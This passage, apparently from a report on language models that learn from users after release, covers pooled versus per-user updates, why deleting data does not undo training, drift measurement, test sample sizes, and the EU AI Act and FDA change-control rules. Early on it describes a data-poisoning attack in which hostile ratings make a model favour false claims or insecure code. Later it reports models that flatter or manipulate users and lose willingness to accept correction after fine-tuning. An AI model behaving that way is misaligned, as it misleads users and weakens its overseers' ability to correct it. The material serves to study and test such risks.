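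Adding ordinary feedback did not cancel the effect of the hostile examples. In a test with false financial news, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time when 100 hostile examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without them. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is about other subjects and pushes it in unrelated directions. A larger dataset also usually means more training steps, so hostile examples may keep an influence in central training that a federated average would dilute.

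The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the financial news, it had no effect with up to 5,000 training examples. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. The attack worked far better when it favoured something the model could already do. After training, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks contained a known security flaw. The results come from open models, and a commercial provider may filter out such ratings.

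### The case for pooling

Against these risks stands a good deal of evidence that ordinary conversations can improve a model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four models on 14,000 real conversations without any ratings. Their method uses the user's next message. If someone asks for a one-word answer, gets a sentence and complains, the same model can usually tell from the complaint which words were unwanted. For each token of the original answer, the method computes

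A = log p(token, with the user's next message) − log p(token, without it)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the token. If the complaint lowers an unwanted word's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, A is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in future. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | IFEval (instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and code) | ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
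|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Many of the gains are below one point, but the only clear loss was the smallest model's 1.2 points on mathematics and code. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model agrees with people who are wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method increases whatever the user finds rewarding, which would include flattery for users who enjoy it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* also warns about this kind of training when a developer repeats it many times, which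 these results don't cover.

Pooling also gives the operator only one model to test. A provider with 10,000 personal adapters would have to run its safety tests 10,000 times after each round of updates, whereas a pooled model needs one run, and one rollback if something goes wrong. That single run can be far more thorough, provided it includes conversations with the kinds of people the model might treat differently. Williams and colleagues expect the manipulation they found to be worse with an adapter for each user, because training could then fit one person's weaknesses directly.

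Pooling may not deliver everything its supporters want from deployment. Dwarkesh Podcast compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more classroom case studies but no internship. Part of what an intern learns is how one particular office works, and averaging tends to remove that knowledge unless the model can tell from the conversation which office it is in. Pooling works best on what users have in common, as in Xie and colleagues' comparison, where one shared adapter delivered much of the benefit of tuning on user data.

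Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would keep a bad update within one company but leave more models to test. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to limit each update to the conditions that the feedback supports. If someone asks for a shorter email, the model should perhaps write shorter emails, but it should not shorten its medical advice because of that request. The method also has to recognise messages that justify no lasting change. An update with the wrong scope does more damage in a pooled model than in a private adapter, because it also affects people whose needs the original user never mentioned.

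How widely an operator should apply pooled updates depends on how well users can judge the answers. Frequent pooled updates seem reasonable for code suggestions, because users notice most mistakes and the developer can measure whether they keep the suggested edits. The case is much weaker for personal advice, because the people who are harmed may be the ones who give the best ratings, and a single bad release can reach all of them at once.

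### Why deleting one user's data doesn't undo its effect

Users can ask a company to delete their conversations, which keeps those conversations out of later training. Deletion doesn't change weights that have already been trained on them, and subtracting one user's contribution works no better for pooled updates than for other accumulated updates.

Suppose a shared weight starts at 0 and each device moves it halfway towards its own user's target. In the first round, Ana's target is 4 and Ben's is 0, so their devices return 2 and 0, which average to 1. Ana then leaves and deletes her data. In the second round, Ben and a new user, Carl, both have a target of 0, so their devices move the weight from 1 to 0.5.

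| How the operator treats Ana's data | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Deletes the data and leaves the model alone | 0.5 |
| Also subtracts her first-round contribution of 1 | −0.5 |
| Trains again from the start without her | 0 |

Subtracting Ana's contribution removes too much, because Ben's and Carl's updates had already corrected half of it. The operator may also have no record of her contribution, since McMahan and colleagues see no reason to store updates once the server has applied them.

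Retraining from the start gives the right answer in this example, but it is expensive for a large model. Live training adds another difficulty because Cursor's users react to the current version of the model. If Ana helped to shape Monday's version, then on Tuesday everyone is reacting to a model she influenced. Retraining on the stored logs without her entries would still include those reactions. Restoring a version from before she joined would avoid this, but it would also discard everything the model had learned since.

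For most users the remaining effect is tiny. In the example with 10,000 users, one person's individual part contributes about 0.001 to the pooled weight after 100 rounds. Hostile ratings are more serious, because the model still gives the false answers after the provider discovers and deletes the ratings. To correct those answers, the provider has to return to an earlier version or train the model further.

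## How can lasting change be detected and tested?

An operator can test whether a change has lasted by asking the model the same questions before it adapts and at several points afterwards. The questions must be unrelated to the material the model adapted to, and, as in the KAUST experiments, the model must not learn from them.

### The same questions at five points

Each test needs a control, a second copy of the model that receives the same inputs in the same order but discards its updates. It has the same conversation in its context window and the same saved notes, so a consistent difference between the copies must come from the updates. If m is the share of answers with some unwanted feature, the same subtraction that Luo and colleagues used for prediction loss gives the effect of the updates:

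E = [m(updated, after) − m(updated, before)] − [m(control, after) − m(control, before)]

Suppose the model in the earlier example, which edits legal prose and then writes recipes, wrote 2% of its recipes in numbered clauses before the session. Straight after the session, the updated copy does so 30% of the time and the control, which still has contracts in its context window, 22% of the time. The updates account for 8 of the 28 added points. In a new session the next morning, the figures are 9% and 2%, so a 7-point change has lasted.

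The table gives the result to expect at each point if the policy works as intended.

| When the operator asks | Reset per sequence | Memory carried across sessions | Adapter per user | Updates pooled across users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| After adaptation, before any reset | Difference | Difference | Difference once the adapter has trained | Difference once a new version is out |
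| After a reset | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| In a fresh session, same user | No difference | Difference | Difference | Difference |
| From another user | No difference | No difference | No difference | Difference |

Before adaptation, the two copies are identical, so any gap between their scores is due to chance. The operator can judge later gaps against this one. If the model's memory or adapter is already months old, the operator should also compare the model with the version first released. If each monthly test compared scores only with the previous month's, a drift of one point a month would seem harmless, though it would add up to 12 points after a year.

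**After adaptation**, the test measures how the model behaves while the updates are active. If the parameters reset for each sequence, the operator has to run the test in the middle of a document. If updates are pooled, a difference in the results before the next release would mean that the service is changing shared weights when it shouldn't.

**After a reset**, no difference should remain under any policy. A per-sequence reset is automatic. Under the other three policies, the operator can copy the model and clear the copy's memory, delete its adapter or restore an earlier version. The two copies should now be the same model, so the operator can compare their output probabilities directly, and these should match apart from rounding. Any remaining difference usually has a traceable cause, such as leftover momentum, an old attention cache, or a restored version that already contained the change.

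If the two copies answer differently in a fresh session and no one requested a reset, the difference is a fault only under the reset policy. A carried memory or an adapter is supposed to change later answers, so under the other policies the operator has to judge whether the user would want the change. Saved notes must be available to both copies or to neither.

**Requests from another user** should show a difference only if updates are pooled across users. Some of these requests should run at the same time as the first user's, because a fault in how the server separates them would appear only then. The right control for pooled updates is a version trained without the new user data. The previous release is a poor substitute because it usually differs in other ways too, as it did with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update.

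An operator can look for leaks with fewer resources by having test accounts teach the model an invented fact and then asking about it from other accounts. If the fact turns up, something has leaked, but its absence proves little. Saka's experiments suggest that updates can carry style and vocabulary between users without carrying any fact that a question could retrieve.

The operator should repeat the tests after long use, since some models collapse only after many more updates than common benchmarks contain.

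### Measuring drift without grading answers

Grading thousands of answers is slow. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested a quicker measure, which compares the model's output probabilities before and after tuning on a fixed reference set of prompts that never appear in training. For a prompt x, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model is

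KL(x) = Σ p(y | x) [log p(y | x) − log p0(y | x)]

where p0 is the original model's probability for the next token y, p is the tuned model's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The drift score is the average over the reference set. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. It is zero if nothing has changed.

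The measure is convenient for adapters because the operator can get p0 by switching the adapter off instead of storing a second model. It requires one pass per prompt and no grading. It also measures outputs, unlike the distance from W0, which ranked harmful and harmless policies wrongly in the KAUST experiments.

Paula and colleagues took three models of about one billion parameters and trained one rank-8 adapter for each on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples. The table gives the drift in nats after each task, with the average accuracy on all three tasks, in per cent, in brackets. The accuracies for the untuned models are derived from the study's reported gains.

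| Model | Untuned | After central-bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 (40.4) | 3.02 (52.2) | 3.68 (43.8) | 8.02 (32.0) |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0 (38.0) | 0.47 (52.4) | 0.37 (61.0) | 3.27 (59.1) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 (42.5) | 0.49 (53.7) | 0.66 (57.8) | 3.80 (48.5) |

A drift of 8 nats means that the tokens the tuned Gemma favoured were typically about 3,000 times as probable as in the original model.

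Accuracy figures hid harm in two cases. When Gemma was trained on science questions, its science score rose by 0.6 points, but its accuracy on central-bank statements fell by 23.7 points, a loss that a test of the current task alone would have missed. Earlier, after the first task, Gemma's average accuracy was still 12 points above the untuned model's, but its drift was already six times as high as the other models'.

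Llama's average also hid a loss in arithmetic. The average ended 6 points above the untuned model's, but arithmetic accuracy fell from 50.6% to 24.3%. All three models got worse at arithmetic when they trained on it. Their training answers gave only the final number, so the models may have stopped writing out their working, though the study did not test this.

Drift is a poor measure of harm by itself. Qwen's drift score rose almost ninefold after it learned arithmetic, while its average accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. Across 18 tuned versions of the models, higher drift went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). The correlation was −0.85 in the original task order, but when the models learned the tasks in reverse, it was only −0.29 and could have been chance. The 18 versions are repeated measurements of three models, so the pooled correlation partly reflects Gemma having drifted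 most and scored worst. Paula and colleagues conclude that the measure isn't yet ready to set thresholds for intervention.

Part of the drift may reflect only a change in answer format. The measure covers only the first token after each prompt, and the adapters had learned to reply with a bare letter or number. A model that began every reply with a digit would show high drift even if its knowledge were intact.

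Averaging can also hide a serious change that affects few prompts. Suppose a reference set has 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are harmful requests that the original model refuses half the time. If the tuned model never refuses, each of those 20 prompts has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Together they add only 0.014 to the average for the whole set, far less than the drift of 0.37 that accompanied Qwen's best accuracy. The operator should therefore report drift separately for each kind of prompt. Paula and colleagues don't say what their reference set contains, and their tasks don't test refusals, so we can't tell from their results whether measuring drift would reveal a loss of safety.

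### Which alignment traits shift, and when

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured such losses directly. They tuned four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming and tested 15 traits before and after, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and willingness to accept correction. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check.

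Testing four models on 15 traits gave 60 results for each method. Elcock and colleagues counted a trait as unchanged only if the data showed that any difference was smaller than 5 percentage points in either direction.

| Method | Average size of shift (points) | Shifted | Unchanged | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.96 | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.53 | 3 | 47 | 10 |

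Supervised fine-tuning changed traits related to safety, factual accuracy and controllability the most, such as accepting correction and seeking power. Bias and toxicity generally changed less. Since 28 results improved and 30 got worse, an average alignment score could have stayed almost level while individual traits moved by up to 26 points.

Reinforcement learning also did some harm. All three of its shifts were in the largest model, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its refusals but invented facts more often. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because the reinforcement learning runs also used lower learning rates, about half as many steps and a small penalty for departing from the original model.

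Tests during training showed that drift under supervised fine-tuning began early. One model tuned on mathematics had lost 7.4 points on instruction following by the first test and 11.8 points by the end. Other traits got worse and then partly recovered, as sycophancy did in one run. Elcock and colleagues doubt that stopping early would prevent the damage, because much of it can occur by the time the model has learned its task.

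A model's score can recover without the model returning to its earlier state. The group also measured the distance between the model's internal signals for examples of opposite behaviour, such as refusing and complying. This distance kept moving away from its original value even while some behaviour recovered. Changes in the distance also correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 for the seven traits examined. The measure could become a quick check for adapters, but the sign of the correlation differed between traits, so an operator would have to calibrate it for each trait.

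Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning reduced the average shift in two models from 4.68 to 2.29 points at the strongest setting. The penalty pulls every trait back towards the original model, so it can also undo improvements.

These results come from ordinary training runs that updated all of the models' weights, with one run per combination, so they apply most directly to pooled updates. Updating a small adapter or a memory module might change different traits. In either case, a developer who tunes a model on mathematics has to test much more than its mathematical ability.

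### How many questions are enough?

A 5-point margin is wide for rare behaviour. If harmful answers rose from 2% to 6%, a large enough test with that margin would count the trait as unchanged. To detect smaller rises, the operator needs many prompts. For two rates p1 and p2, the number per arm, meaning for each of the two copies, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

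The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 2% and 4%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per arm |
|---|---|
| 2% and 6% | 370 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
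| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Elcock and colleagues used a refusal test with 400 prompts. With 400 prompts per arm, the chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% is only about 38%.

Testing many traits requires even more prompts. With 15 independent traits and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. Dividing the 5% by 15 brings the overall risk back to about 5% but raises the number of prompts needed per arm for each trait from 1,140 to about 2,070.

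The five-point design can require fewer prompts because both copies answer the same ones. The formula assumes that the two sets of answers are independent, but on many prompts both copies' answers will receive the same verdict, and only the other prompts provide information about the change. In the best case, where an update makes 2% of answers newly unwanted and corrects none, about 400 prompts are enough. An operator can't count on this in advance, so 1,140 is the safer number to plan for.

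A full round at five points takes nine runs, because the two copies are identical before adaptation and need only one run at that point. At 1,140 prompts per run, that makes about 10,300 answers to grade for a single trait.

### One shared model or a million private ones

A company with one shared model can run these tests before every release. Each release stays fixed until the next, so the results still apply to the model people are using. If the weights reset for each sequence, the starting weights are just as stable, and the operator only has to add tests on a sample of documents to see how the model behaves partway through them.

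Testing a million private adapters with 1,140 prompts each would require 1.14 billion answers, even if all the adapters shared one control. The operator could instead send one prompt to each of 1,140 adapters, but that would measure only the average rate across adapters. An average of 2% could mean that every user gets an unwanted answer once in 50 requests, or that 2% of users get one on every request.

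Sampling whole adapters avoids this ambiguity but can miss the few that have gone wrong. If a fraction f of adapters are faulty, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose that 1,000 of the million adapters are faulty. The operator would have to test about 3,000 adapters to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty one, and testing that many would take 3.4 million answers. About 75 healthy adapters in the sample would also look worse than the control by chance, so the operator would have to retest all the adapters that looked worse. Even then, nearly all the faulty adapters would stay in use.

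It is more practical to measure drift on a reference set whenever an adapter trains, then run the full test on the adapters that have drifted furthest and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample can catch harmful changes that have small drift scores.

Test results for a continuously updated memory go out of date almost at once. If an agent's memory updates every 20 seconds, as assumed earlier, the results of an hour-long test describe a state that is already 180 updates old. The operator can freeze the memory between tests, which limits what it learns, or let it keep updating and save a tested copy to restore if needed. Testing the update rule on many typical histories before release is also worthwhile, but it can't cover everything users will write.

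### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses learning after release in its rules for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first consists of systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second consists of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products, where those laws require an outside assessment. A general writing assistant that learns its user's style would normally fall outside both groups, but it can come under the rules if a company turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants.

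Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market or enter service. Providers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops), and must take measures against any loops that remain. For example, a recruitment system may rank one group of applicants too low, so the employer hires fewer of them and the next update trains on those decisions. Running the same set of applications through every version would reveal any growing gap between that group's rankings and those of other applicants.

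The Article doesn't prescribe such a test or say how long an update must last to count as learning, so it is unclear whether the Article covers a system that resets after every document. It also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. When a system keeps changing, its declared accuracy is reliable only if later tests confirm it.

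Article 43 of the AI Act governs the conformity assessment, in which a provider demonstrates that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. By its own notice, the page doesn't yet include amendments made in July 2026. However, the Act's definition of a substantial modification, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment.

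The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Article 15 until 2 December 2027 for systems with Annex III purposes and until 2 August 2028 for those linked to Annex I products. The postponement doesn't list the part of the Act that contains Article 43. But the Article 43 assessment checks the postponed requirements, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

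High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is an open question whether a system's own learning could count as a significant design change.

### How far can a provider plan for learning?

A provider can't list the future weights of a model that learns from its users, but it can describe the update rule, the permitted range of behaviour and the test that blocks an update outside that range. Such a description would fit the interpretation in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE. The paper's series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. According to CERRE, performance changes from online learning may be exempt if the provider anticipated and assessed them, but they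 must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

In practice, it is hard to tell when a change counts as a substantial modification. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer periodically retrains a recruitment system on the latest 12 months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. CERRE suggests that guidelines could list signs of a substantial modification, including significant changes in bias or robustness, and give numerical thresholds where feasible. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines when the paper appeared in June 2026.

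Planned updates can also harm a system that nobody has changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first system's scores. If the first adapts to a new patient population under an approved plan, its accuracy may improve while the second starts to miss deteriorating patients. Testing each system alone would not reveal the fault, so the hospital would have to run the same patient records through the two systems together, before and after the update.

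### The FDA's plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach for medical devices with AI-enabled software. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), follows a first final version from December 2024. A manufacturer describes its intended changes in a plan and submits it with the application to market the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Some changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

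The guidance distinguishes changes that a manufacturer makes to all devices from changes that adapt a device to one site or patient. A pooled update is the first kind, and the manufacturer can test it once before release. If each hospital or patient has a separate adapter, the changes are of the second kind. The adapted versions don't exist when the FDA reviews the plan for them, so the plan has to rely on the update procedure and its limits. The manufacturer would also need a way to test each version on site, where there may be far fewer than 1,140 suitable cases.
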